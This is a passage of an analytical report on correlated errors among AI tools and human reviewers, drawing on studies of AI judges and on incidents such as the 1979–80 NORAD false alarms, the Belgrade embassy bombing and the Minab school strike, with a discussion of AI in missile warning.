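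*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found lower correlations, between 0.13 and 0.28 across 68 groups drawn from a panel of ten judges. Judges still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style or training seed (the random starting point of training). On one dataset, judges from the same family resembled each other more, but the ten were still equivalent to only 3.4 independent judges there.

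| Panel | Mean error correlation | Worth in independent tools | Worth of three tools at that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro: three forecasting models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*: nine judges | 0.39 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*: ten judges | about 0.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show that newer models are more independent. It does suggest that three cells using different language models would be better protected against shared errors than three cells using the same one, but much less protected than three cells whose errors were independent.

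Two tools can also be wrong about the same case in different ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter measure: how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the comparisons in which at least one of them is wrong. If the only possible verdicts are "attack" and "no attack", two tools that are both wrong must give the same answer. But if the cells must identify what a satellite has detected, and one tool labels a pipeline fire "missile" while the other labels it "meteor", the disagreement might lead someone to notice the fire.

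### Tools that work by different methods

The most encouraging figures come from AI systems that review scientific papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) tested 12 systems on recent papers with planted errors. They report an average correlation of 0.39 across ten of the systems on the astrophysics papers. This correlation is based on the share of errors each system found in each paper, so it shows only that the systems tended to struggle with the same papers.

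For common-mode failure, the correlation on individual errors matters more. Among six reviewer systems, it ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, which would make three such reviewers equivalent to between 2.1 and 1.4 independent ones. On errors in citations and numbers, however, the correlation between two of the systems, SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code, was only about 0.04. SKEPTHICAL, which the researchers built, retrieves and reads the works that a paper cites, while Claude Code wrote and ran short programs to check the paper's numbers.

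At that correlation, the two systems together would miss about 2 per cent of the numerical errors, since one found 80 per cent of them and the other 91 per cent. They would still miss about 40 per cent of the citation errors despite the low correlation, because neither was good at finding those.

SKEPTHICAL uses several companies' models, including the one that ran Claude Code, so a difference in method may lead two tools to fail on different cases even when they share a component. This reading is plausible, but each kind of error had only about 45 examples, so the true correlation could easily be 0.3. In addition, a language model planted the errors, and these may be easier to separate than the errors scientists make.

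### Whether people catch what machines miss

Analysts working without tools differ from a tool more than one tool differs from another, and doctors' diagnostic errors seem to reflect this. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a comparison by Zöller and colleagues in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases. A physician's errors differed from a model's more than two models' errors differed from each other. If that holds elsewhere, adding a person to a group of models would help more than adding another model of similar accuracy.

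However, Amoei and colleagues also cite a breast-screening study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which found that lesions that are hard for radiologists are also hard for AI. In two experiments described earlier, unaided people also did worse on the cases that the tool got wrong. Alberdi's unaided readers missed 54 per cent of the cancers on films that the program left unmarked, compared with 10 per cent on films it marked correctly. In Berger and colleagues' datasets, people without advice erred on 43 per cent of the cases that the AI got wrong, compared with 27 per cent of the cases it got right.

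In the three-cell example, an unaided cell reduced unanimous errors if it erred on fewer than about 60 per cent of the events that the tool got wrong, but it improved the majority verdict only if it erred on fewer than about 30 per cent of them. Both 43 and 54 per cent fall between those limits. This supports using an unaided cell to prevent unanimous mistakes, but gives little reason to expect more accurate majority verdicts. It is only a rough guide, because the limits depend on invented error rates.

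Tests with language puzzles show how much the overlap varies with the task and the model:

- *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) used problems from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The parts that few human contestants solved were usually the parts that few models solved, with a rank correlation of 0.57.
- In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, models also did better on items that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model mentioned, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong, and the researchers could not find a single reason for this.
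- *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite gap. Models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92 per cent of the time in puzzles where people found them easy.

Although none of these puzzles resembles a satellite reading, they show that a model's average score is a poor guide to whether a person would catch its mistakes, and that a figure for one model may not apply to its successor.

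The separation can also disappear once a person or a model has access to the other's work. Amoei and colleagues describe a trial in which a language model gave its diagnosis either before or after the clinician. In a later analysis of 58 cases, the model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list 48 per cent of the time when it went second, and 3 per cent when it went first. The model may have copied some good ideas, but a warning centre that uses a model to check an analyst's verdict should get the model's answer before giving it that verdict.

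### Auditing paired errors

To find out how much a tool's errors overlap with its own staff's, an organisation has to test both on the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose a way for hospitals to do this before they adopt a language model. The clinician records a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, scores both answers against a standard that it chose in advance, and sorts the cases into four groups:

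| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | Shared success | Error that the model could introduce |
| Clinician wrong | Error that the model could prevent | Common-mode failure |

Two models may each be right on 90 per cent of cases, while one is wrong on the same cases as the clinicians and the other is right on the cases they get wrong. This difference shows up only in the four separate counts. The hospital should then repeat the exercise with clinicians who use the model, since the first round can't show how far they will follow it.

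Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases in which only the clinician is wrong in 8 per cent, only the model in 6 per cent, and both in 1.5 per cent. The clinician's total error rate is then 9.5 per cent and the model's is 7.5 per cent, so independent errors would coincide in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71 per cent of cases. The example's rate of 1.5 per cent is 2.1 times that. Yet the error correlation is only about 0.10, which would look reassuring on its own, so an audit should report the rate of joint failure as well as the correlation.

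The main difficulty is sample size, because a small audit can reveal excessive overlap in errors but can rarely show that the overlap is acceptable. The 1.5 per cent represents just 15 cases, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 2.5 per cent. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected under independence, and requiring more cases if the confidence interval includes that limit. At these error rates, a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3 per cent of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60 per cent of audits with 20,000.

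Missile warning would need far larger samples. If two cells failed together once in 10,000 events, an auditor would need 100,000 events with known outcomes to expect ten joint failures. After n cases without a joint failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If an auditor had scored all 1,544 routine display conferences that American command posts held in 1979 and found no joint error, the true rate on harmless events could still have been about one in 500.

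Starting with the tool's known failures would take less of the reviewers' time. If unaided reviewers judge 100 of those cases, mixed with ordinary ones so that they can't guess which are which, the measured share they get wrong will be accurate to within about 10 percentage points. If the tool errs on 2 per cent of events and people get 40 per cent of its failures wrong, both fail on 0.8 per cent of events, plus or minus 0.2 percentage points. Collecting 100 failures would still require running such a tool on about 5,000 events with known outcomes. Simulated attacks could supply the events, but they would include only attacks that the simulation's designers had thought of.

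An organisation that doesn't know the outcomes of its cases can still count how often its tools disagree. Sasahara and colleagues compare a panel's rate of disagreement with the rate expected from independent advisers of the same accuracy, and call an unexplained shortfall a "dissent deficit". Three independent tools that are each right 70 per cent of the time should split on 63 per cent of cases. If they split on only 20 per cent, they may be making the same errors. Easy cases would also reduce disagreement, so a deficit is a reason to investigate but can't replace an audit.

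Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published the four counts for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed language model, so their proposal is untested. It would be hardest to maintain where suppliers update their models often, because each major update requires a new audit.

### Several AI advisers at once

An organisation with three tools could show all three answers to every cell instead of giving each cell its own. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people respond to such a panel. In the main experiment, 260 participants each judged 50 cases. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered once, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer.

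The advisers were simple statistical models, each of which was right on exactly 70 per cent of the cases, and GPT-4o wrote their explanations. On two of the tasks, three advisers helped slightly more than one. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7 per cent with three advisers and 70.6 per cent with one. Five advisers were no better than three.

The danger arose when all three advisers agreed on a wrong answer. The table shows how often participants who were right at first kept their answer when most of the panel was wrong.

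| Task | All three AIs wrong | Two wrong, one right |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

If three cells each had the right answer on an income case and reacted independently at these rates, all three would abandon it 49 per cent of the time after unanimous wrong advice and 6 per cent of the time after split advice. Tsuchiya and Baba did not choose at random which cases produced agreement, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

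The paper describes the effect as pressure to conform, but most participants did not report feeling pushed. Average ratings of pressure stayed below 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some participants explained that a majority seemed more likely to be right, which is sensible if the advisers err independently. When three independent advisers, each 70 per cent accurate, all agree, they are right about 93 per cent of the time. Three copies of one such adviser would always agree, but would be right only 70 per cent of the time. The advisers in the study were somewhere in between, since they had all learned from the same 500 examples, and participants could not tell how much weight to give their agreement.

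A single dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep a correct answer. Showing every cell the whole panel of tools works well when the tools give different answers, but when they make the same error, it gives every cell the same strong reason to accept it. Giving each cell only one tool avoids this false agreement, although correlated errors will still mislead several cells at once.

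## Incidents in which several checks relied on one faulty source

Unlike researchers running an experiment, staff in real incidents did not know where the error was and often had to find it after colleagues had accepted the same information. Investigators have reconstructed several of these incidents in enough detail to establish who checked what, which sources they shared and whether anyone had independent evidence.

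### A simulated attack on every screen

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely reported a mass Soviet missile attack on North America. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, found that test data simulating an attack had accidentally entered the computers that were processing live warnings.

According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which comments on declassified documents, software was simulating an attack to test NORAD's computers, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes newspaper reports that a technician had loaded the wrong training tape as misleading. NORAD's commander told the Air Force that he wasn't sure whether a person, a computer or both had caused the failure, and nobody managed to reproduce it exactly.

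All four command posts saw the attack on their screens, so it didn't look like a local glitch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. It also looked like a plausible first strike, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. But all four posts were displaying the output of NORAD's computers, so an officer who phoned another post for a second opinion would have heard the same false report.

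The sensors themselves provided the evidence from outside this shared source. Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data had still not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided against retaliation, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. By then bomber crews had boarded their planes. At least ten fighters took off during the alert, as did the President's airborne command post, without him aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false alarm almost from the start. That may be true, but they were defending their own performance to a senator looking into it.

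Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later ran the CIA, recounts one of these alarms in his memoirs. An assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to phone the President, the assistant called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches, and this report from a different source stopped the error. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979, although the hour fits the alarm of 3 June 1980 at least as well.

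NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the incident, and its officers told Hart that the request failed for lack of funds. Afterwards the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the live system, which removed one way for a simulation to reach every command post.

### A faulty chip and screens that disagreed

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's officers phoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller sent the bomber crews to start their engines as a precaution. The screen cleared, then showed an attack by land-based missiles. Later, a screen at the Pentagon showed submarine-launched missiles.

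The displays at different sites therefore disagreed, and this helped expose the fault. Air Force staff told investigators for Hart and Goldwater that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were false. The staff gave three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the posts were receiving "significantly different indications". Nobody recorded which reason persuaded whom, so it is impossible to say how much the disagreement contributed beyond the lack of sensor detections.

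The senators traced the fault to a chip in the equipment that put NORAD's results into messages for the other command posts. To check that the lines were working, NORAD sent these messages continuously, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s, which made the test messages look like warnings of a real attack. The errors occurred at random, affecting different numbers in messages to different command posts.

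This incident differed from November's in where the fault occurred. In November, the simulated attack entered the system before NORAD's computers produced their common picture, so every post saw the same coherent attack. The chip corrupted the messages after that stage, and differently for each post. If it had written the same plausible number into every message, SAC and the Pentagon would have agreed, and two of the three reasons for doubt would have disappeared. Only the sensors and NORAD's own screens would still have contradicted the alarm.

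Sensor data might also have been less reassuring on another day. In March 1980, the Soviet Union had launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and the flight path of one appeared at first to extend to the United States. If the chip had failed during that exercise, officers who checked the warning against satellite data would have found real launches. According to the National Security Archive, Scott Sagan argued that a false alert during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have been more dangerous.

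SAC already had independent evidence on another screen, because it received some satellite and radar data directly as well as through NORAD. But its duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. After June, under most conditions, he had to compare the two sources first.

NORAD's staff had the correct data but could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. Engineers gave them a display of outgoing messages and wrote programs to check that each message matched the data behind it. They also changed the line-check messages so they no longer resembled attack warnings. GAO attributed the June alarms partly to the earlier lack of such software checks, not only to the chip.

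There was some doubt that the chip was at fault. NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June to find the fault, and the false warnings returned on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that afternoon, described the information as almost identical to that of 3 June. But the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter in July that engineers had not been able to make the suspected chip fail again in tests.

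Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way come close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data at every step. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both statements can be right, because a premature reaction might be a bomber taking off unnecessarily, which is far short of an attack.

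Part of the response continued after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference on 3 June mainly to make sure everyone understood that there was no threat. The conference automatically prompted the Pacific Command's airborne command post to prepare for takeoff, and the aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no attack was under way. Stray data had been dismissed well, but the senators also worried that officers might mistake a real attack for a false alarm if it began while they were still looking for the source of an earlier one.

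### An embassy missing from the databases

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. Although Tenet was accounting for his own agency's error, he described its failures in unusual detail.

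The CIA had the supply agency's street address but needed coordinates. An officer estimated them from three maps, none of which showed the building, using a method the military teaches for land navigation. The method gives only an approximate position and is not suitable for aiming bombs, and the officer picked the wrong building.

Participants in three meetings at the CIA then discussed the target without asking how the officer had found its location. The package that went to the military contained no warning about the method, so reviewers at the U.S. European Command and the Pentagon's Joint Staff assumed that the coordinates were sound. They checked the coordinates against a database, but an analyst had taken the database's location from the same nomination. Tenet called this process circular, since it could only confirm that two records of the same guess matched.

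A separate check looked for embassies, hospitals and schools near the target. It could have prevented the bombing despite the wrong coordinates, but every database that listed the embassy still had the address it had left in 1996, some four miles away. In another statement, the CIA mainly blamed the databases of three organisations: the Defense Intelligence Agency, the national mapping agency and European Command. Consulting all three gave no more protection than consulting one, because they shared the same error. The Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* adds that the government's 1997 map also put the embassy at its old address and did not label the building that NATO bombed.

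American officials had visited the new embassy, some CIA employees knew where it was, and the government had a 1997 report with the correct address. But nobody had entered this information in the databases or asked the people who knew. Satellite images did not help identify the building because they showed no flags or other markings on it.

One intelligence officer doubted the target. He had heard of it by chance and remembered seeing information that the supply agency was a block away. Three days before the bombing he phoned an officer at the task force in Naples, and that evening he found information that supported his memory. He didn't know the building was on the target list, and he left for a training course without passing the information on. When he returned on the day of the strike and learned that it was on the list, he phoned Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way.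 The people he reached thought he meant that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the supply agency.

This officer based his judgment on a source that the reviewers did not share, as an unaided cell is supposed to do. But he had no formal part in the review, and no procedure allowed a doubt raised outside it to stop the strike. An unaided cell may fail in the same way if a commander treats its disagreement as a casual query.

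In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre (1999), said that senior officers who approved targets did not normally ask whether each one was in the right place, because they assumed that the earlier stage had settled that. They asked whether it was legitimate, how it served the war and how many civilians it might endanger. Hamre thought they would have questioned this location if the file had described how the analyst found it. He suggested including the method in the file, with stricter standards for city offices than for large, distinctive targets such as oil refineries.

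*Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (Hess, 2000) reported that Tenet had listed the poor state of intelligence databases among his main concerns in a secret document two months before the bombing. He told Congress afterwards that keeping databases current was unrewarding work and often the first thing to stop when resources were short. Analysts also prioritized recording targets over recording places to avoid, so the safety check depended on the least maintained part of the data.

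### A fingerprint that four examiners matched to the wrong man

Bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people on 11 March 2004. Spanish police found a bag of detonators with fingerprints on it and sent images to the FBI. A computer search of the FBI's database returned 20 candidates for one of the prints, and an examiner wrongly concluded that it belonged to the fourth candidate, Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A second examiner checked the match and agreed, as did a supervisor. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and an expert appointed by the court also wrongly identified the print as his.

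The two fingerprints were unusually similar, and the Justice Department's inspector general thought the computer search had helped produce this coincidence (*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case*, 2006). In a database of tens of millions of people, the nearest wrong candidate can resemble the true source far more closely than any print an examiner would meet by chance. Such a search tends to give examiners the wrong candidates they find hardest to reject, so the tool's errors and theirs occur in the same cases.

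According to the inspector general, the first examiner's reasoning became circular because, after seeing Mayfield's clear print, he began to find its features in the blurred print from Madrid. The verifying examiners knew that a colleague had already declared a match, so they were not starting from the prints alone. Some laboratories now use blind verification, which hides the first conclusion from the second examiner. That would remove the influence of the first verdict, but the second examiner would still be comparing the same misleadingly similar prints.

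The Spanish police told the FBI in April that their own comparison was negative. The FBI sent an examiner to Madrid to defend its conclusion instead of redoing its comparison. On 19 May, the day the court's expert agreed with the FBI, the Spanish police identified an Algerian, Ouhnane Daoud, as the source of the print. Mayfield was free the next day, and the FBI withdrew its identification soon afterwards.

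Three further opinions on the same pair of prints did not expose the error. A second organisation, which had not committed itself to Mayfield, exposed it by finding a better candidate. The case can't show how much each influence mattered. Experiments with reordered lists suggest that ranking high on the list makes a false match more likely, but Mayfield's print was fourth out of 20, which is weak evidence that rank misled anyone here.

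### Aircraft that a computer labelled as missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March it destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after its computer classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. On 2 April it shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the computer classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

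The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for radar-seeking missiles were too broad, so a descending aircraft could meet them. Military aircraft also carry equipment that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio signal. This second safeguard should have caught the error, but the Tornado's equipment had probably failed. The Patriot crew received no answer, which was consistent with the computer's label because a missile would not answer either.

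Evidence from outside the battery might have corrected both. Other units were tracking friendly aircraft, but this battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew did not have that information. They also believed the missile was coming towards them and had about a minute to decide. Under those conditions, it is hard to blame them for accepting the label.

The Tornado shooting is a weaker example of common-mode failure among parallel cells than the other incidents, because one crew made the decision and no other team separately assessed the track. It is a clearer example of a commission error, which is how *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) classifies the Patriot case. The paper contrasts the Army with the Navy, whose policies for its Aegis combat system gave more weight to human judgment. The Navy's approach is not a complete remedy, because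 a human who distrusts the machine can also kill the wrong people, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reached a similar view of the Army's procedures. The Patriot operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

### A school in a military target database

On 28 February 2026, at the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

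The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported that the Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had still not published the results in July. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress called for their release that month. The fullest account of the inquiry comes from Bloomberg, which interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials, and from other outlets that summarised its report. This account is much more reliable than rumour, but officials who speak anonymously about a disaster may have reasons to shift the blame.

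The central failure resembles the one in Belgrade. The main military targeting database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An American analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a separate system that did not feed the main database, according to the Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that staff looked at the building again in later years and still did not update the entry.

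Commercial satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by 2017, and a football pitch and brightly painted buildings in 2018. The New York Times found that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. Images that old would date from around 2019, after the walls and pitch had appeared, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile without the Pentagon's own findings.

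American planners used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines data from more than 150 sources and helps staff select targets. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at U.S. Central Command had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and there is no evidence that the program malfunctioned.

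The two statements may both be true, in which case nobody was comparing the sources. Staff who believe that software has compared them have less reason to do so themselves. But Maven could have detected a conflict between the analyst's note and the database only if it had received both and had been designed to compare them. A tool that combines many sources may still lack the one that contradicts the rest.

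The pace of the strikes and cuts to staff removed other chances to catch the mistake. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Maven helped planners finish in minutes much of the preparation that had taken hours in earlier wars, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that study the risk to civilians around a target, and no member of those teams reviewed this site. Such a team might have consulted recent images or noticed that the school operated openly. But it might also have missed the error, because reviewers had apparently examined the building before without correcting the database.

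Palantir has since added functions that search the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to reject a target. One person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. They could catch a repeat of this error if they use recent evidence from outside the main database, but mainly comparing the database with copies of itself would repeat the circular check that failed in Belgrade.

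A United Nations fact-finding mission that examined the strike separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This finding concerns legal responsibility and does not establish how much the database, the software or the shortage of reviewers contributed to the strike.

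### What incident reports cannot show

Investigators study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can't show whether shared sources make failure more likely. If 95 per cent of target reviews used one shared database, about 95 per cent of failed reviews would involve it even if sharing it had no effect on the risk. Measuring the effect would require comparing the failure rates of reviews that shared a source with those of similar reviews that did not.

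The incidents alone also don't provide a failure rate. Belgrade is a partial exception, because Hamre reported that NATO had attacked more than 900 targets. The embassy bombing was the only case in which planners had located the target in the wrong building. With one failure in 900, the underlying rate could plausibly be as high as one in 160. Hamre also listed 30 cases of unintended damage, and in 14 of them investigators had not yet determined whether the cause was human or mechanical error. The list might also omit some mistaken strikes, such as a bomb hitting the wrong empty warehouse.

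To measure how well the reviews worked, investigators would need to know how many wrong locations the reviewers received and how many they caught. Even a perfect count of bombing errors would not be enough, because one bombed embassy could follow either a poor review that caught one of two wrong locations or an excellent one that caught 99 of 100.

Missile warning records have a similar gap. NORAD's spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such events before June 1980. Of the four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, two were about things the sensors had detected and two were about false data. Those four are well documented because they alarmed senior people. The faults that a duty officer dismissed in seconds would be at least as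 useful for judging the system, but most of them went unrecorded.

A shared source can also mislead people for years before anyone recognises the pattern. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves. A single shortfall could look like the work of one dishonest person, and only the number of cases made the software the more likely cause. Collections of incidents leave out any similar failures that nobody has discovered.

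Hindsight makes the missed evidence look clearer than it was. In the Belgrade bombing, the officer whose phone call now seems like an obvious warning never suspected that the building was an embassy. Investigators later found some maps with the right address and others with the wrong one, including some that the Yugoslav government had printed after the embassy moved. A reviewer who had checked a second map might have found the same error that was in the database.

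The 2019 note about Minab presents the same difficulty. It looks decisive now because the strike drew attention to it among everything else that analysts had recorded about possible targets. To judge whether planners should have stopped for such a note, investigators would need to know how many similar notes existed and how many concerned sites that were still military. If nine in ten such doubts proved groundless, acting on all of them would have meant nine unnecessary delays for each mistake avoided. Those delays would be worth accepting to protect a school full of children, but planners would have had to accept them before they knew which note was right.

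## What documents and simulations show about shared tools in missile warning and intelligence

Nobody outside government can inspect the software that American warning centres use now. The public evidence consists of contract announcements, speeches, laws and accounts of workshops, which identify some of the tools and the rules for using them but do not show how often the tools are wrong.

### Tools for missile warning

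The best-documented tool in service is FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), which processes data from the infrared warning satellites. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) reports that the Space Force accepted FORGE's second operational delivery in September 2025 for a squadron at Buckley. An executive at SciTec, which develops the software, said that it uses AI and machine learning "throughout the stack" and that this had made the system far more sensitive, so it could detect more threats, and stealthier ones, sooner. He was describing his own company's product and gave no figures for missed launches or false detections.

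If FORGE's output follows the route that the 2011 STRATCOM instruction specified for Buckley's data, strategic and regional commands both depend on one program. This is an inference, because the announcement names only the squadron that uses FORGE.

The government held separate competitions for pieces of FORGE to avoid depending on a single vendor. SciTec nevertheless won the main data processing in 2022, took on the processing for particular sensors in 2023, and received the contract to complete the underlying framework in 2025. One company's assumptions about what a launch looks like could therefore affect several layers of the system. SciTec also continuously updates the live system, so a faulty update could reach every user at once, and even a good one would need a new audit.

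The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* is a call for proposals, due by 24 September 2026, for a more ambitious tool that is still only planned. The unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, wants software that merges satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports and displays the result within five seconds. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) presents the project as help for operators who face fast objects, short deadlines and unclear data.

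The office also wants confidence scores and data provenance, a record of where each piece of information came from. Provenance could show an analyst that three apparent confirmations came from one satellite. A confidence score is less useful as a check, because a program that misclassifies a pipeline fire as a missile may still produce a high score. The office hopes the software will find patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". Analysts may be unable to confirm such a pattern themselves, and could only decide whether to trust it.

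Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes another project, machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks.

Experts differ on whether AI is already part of nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that participants in a February 2025 workshop broadly agreed that it was, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Shanahan (September 2025) saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its nuclear command systems. Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. The federation counts "classic AI", meaning programs that follow rules written by people, and reports that the United States uses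 it to fuse data from several command centres. The definition hardly matters for common-mode failure, because NORAD's computers gave false warnings to several command posts in 1979 and 1980 without any machine learning.

### Tools for intelligence and planning

Scharre and Depp (2026) judged that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The nuclear use they mention is cybersecurity for command and communications systems. According to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, who commands STRATCOM, has listed AI and new nuclear communications among the Pentagon's current modernisation efforts. This doesn't mean the new communications will contain AI.

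Maven, the targeting software that American planners used in the Iran war, is the clearest example of a shared intelligence platform. Williams (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, links to a Defense One article headlined "Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app" and illustrated with a National Guard soldier looking at its interface. The headline and image suggest that Maven has spread well beyond a few targeting staffs. They don't show which commands share the same data, or that Maven is used for missile warning.

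Shanahan worries that such tools could influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Suppose an image classifier wrongly reports that mobile missile launchers have left their bases. An analyst includes the report in a daily summary, and officers at NORAD, STRATCOM and the Pentagon all read it. If a satellite detects a large fire the next morning, all three centres may be more inclined to interpret it as a launch because the same report led them to expect one, even though the classifier played no part in processing the satellite data.

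Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. Disclosure could reveal that two apparently separate assessments relied on the same model. But the requirement would be hard to enforce once people had copied the model's output into other documents, and Shanahan acknowledges that AI may shape broader assessments without attribution.

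### From the satellite to the senior officer

A person can check fused data only if they have other information to compare it with. The table traces a warning through the system, using the senators' 1980 account, the 2011 instruction, Blair's timeline and the newer announcements. The displays in today's centres are secret, so the last column lists only what a person might be able to read at each step.

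| Step | What the software has done | What a person could still read |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite | Recorded heat as digital measurements | Nothing useful until software draws an image or a graph |
| Ground processing | Separated possible launches from other heat sources | The infrared image and the changes in brightness, if the crew can open them |
| Warning radar | Turned radio echoes into tracks | The radar's own tracks, before anyone combines them with satellite data |
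| Data fusion | Joined reports from several sensors into one event | The separate reports, if the system keeps and displays them |
| Assessment by NORAD and STRATCOM | Presented a location and a probable type | Data direct from one sensor, such as the command posts received in 1980 |
| Conference with senior officers | Reduced the event to a few figures | No raw data in practice, but an officer can ask what a particular sensor shows |

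At the first step, analysts have to rely on software to turn the satellite's infrared measurements from numbers into a picture. Every cell that uses the satellite therefore depends on some shared processing, but an organisation can still choose how much. Drawing the heat as an image requires fewer assumptions than labelling it "missile".

Missed launches are harder to catch than false alarms. If the software wrongly reports a missile, an officer has an event to investigate, but if it discards a real launch as a fire, the other centres receive nothing to question. Only routine checks of unfiltered images, or a different sensor, could find the mistake.

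The radars are the most independent check, but on Blair's timeline they detect intercontinental missiles more than six minutes after the NORAD and STRATCOM teams finish their three-minute assessment. The first assessment of such an attack therefore depends on satellite data, however many centres contribute to it. Radar could still correct that assessment before the President decides, though missiles from nearby submarines would leave less time.

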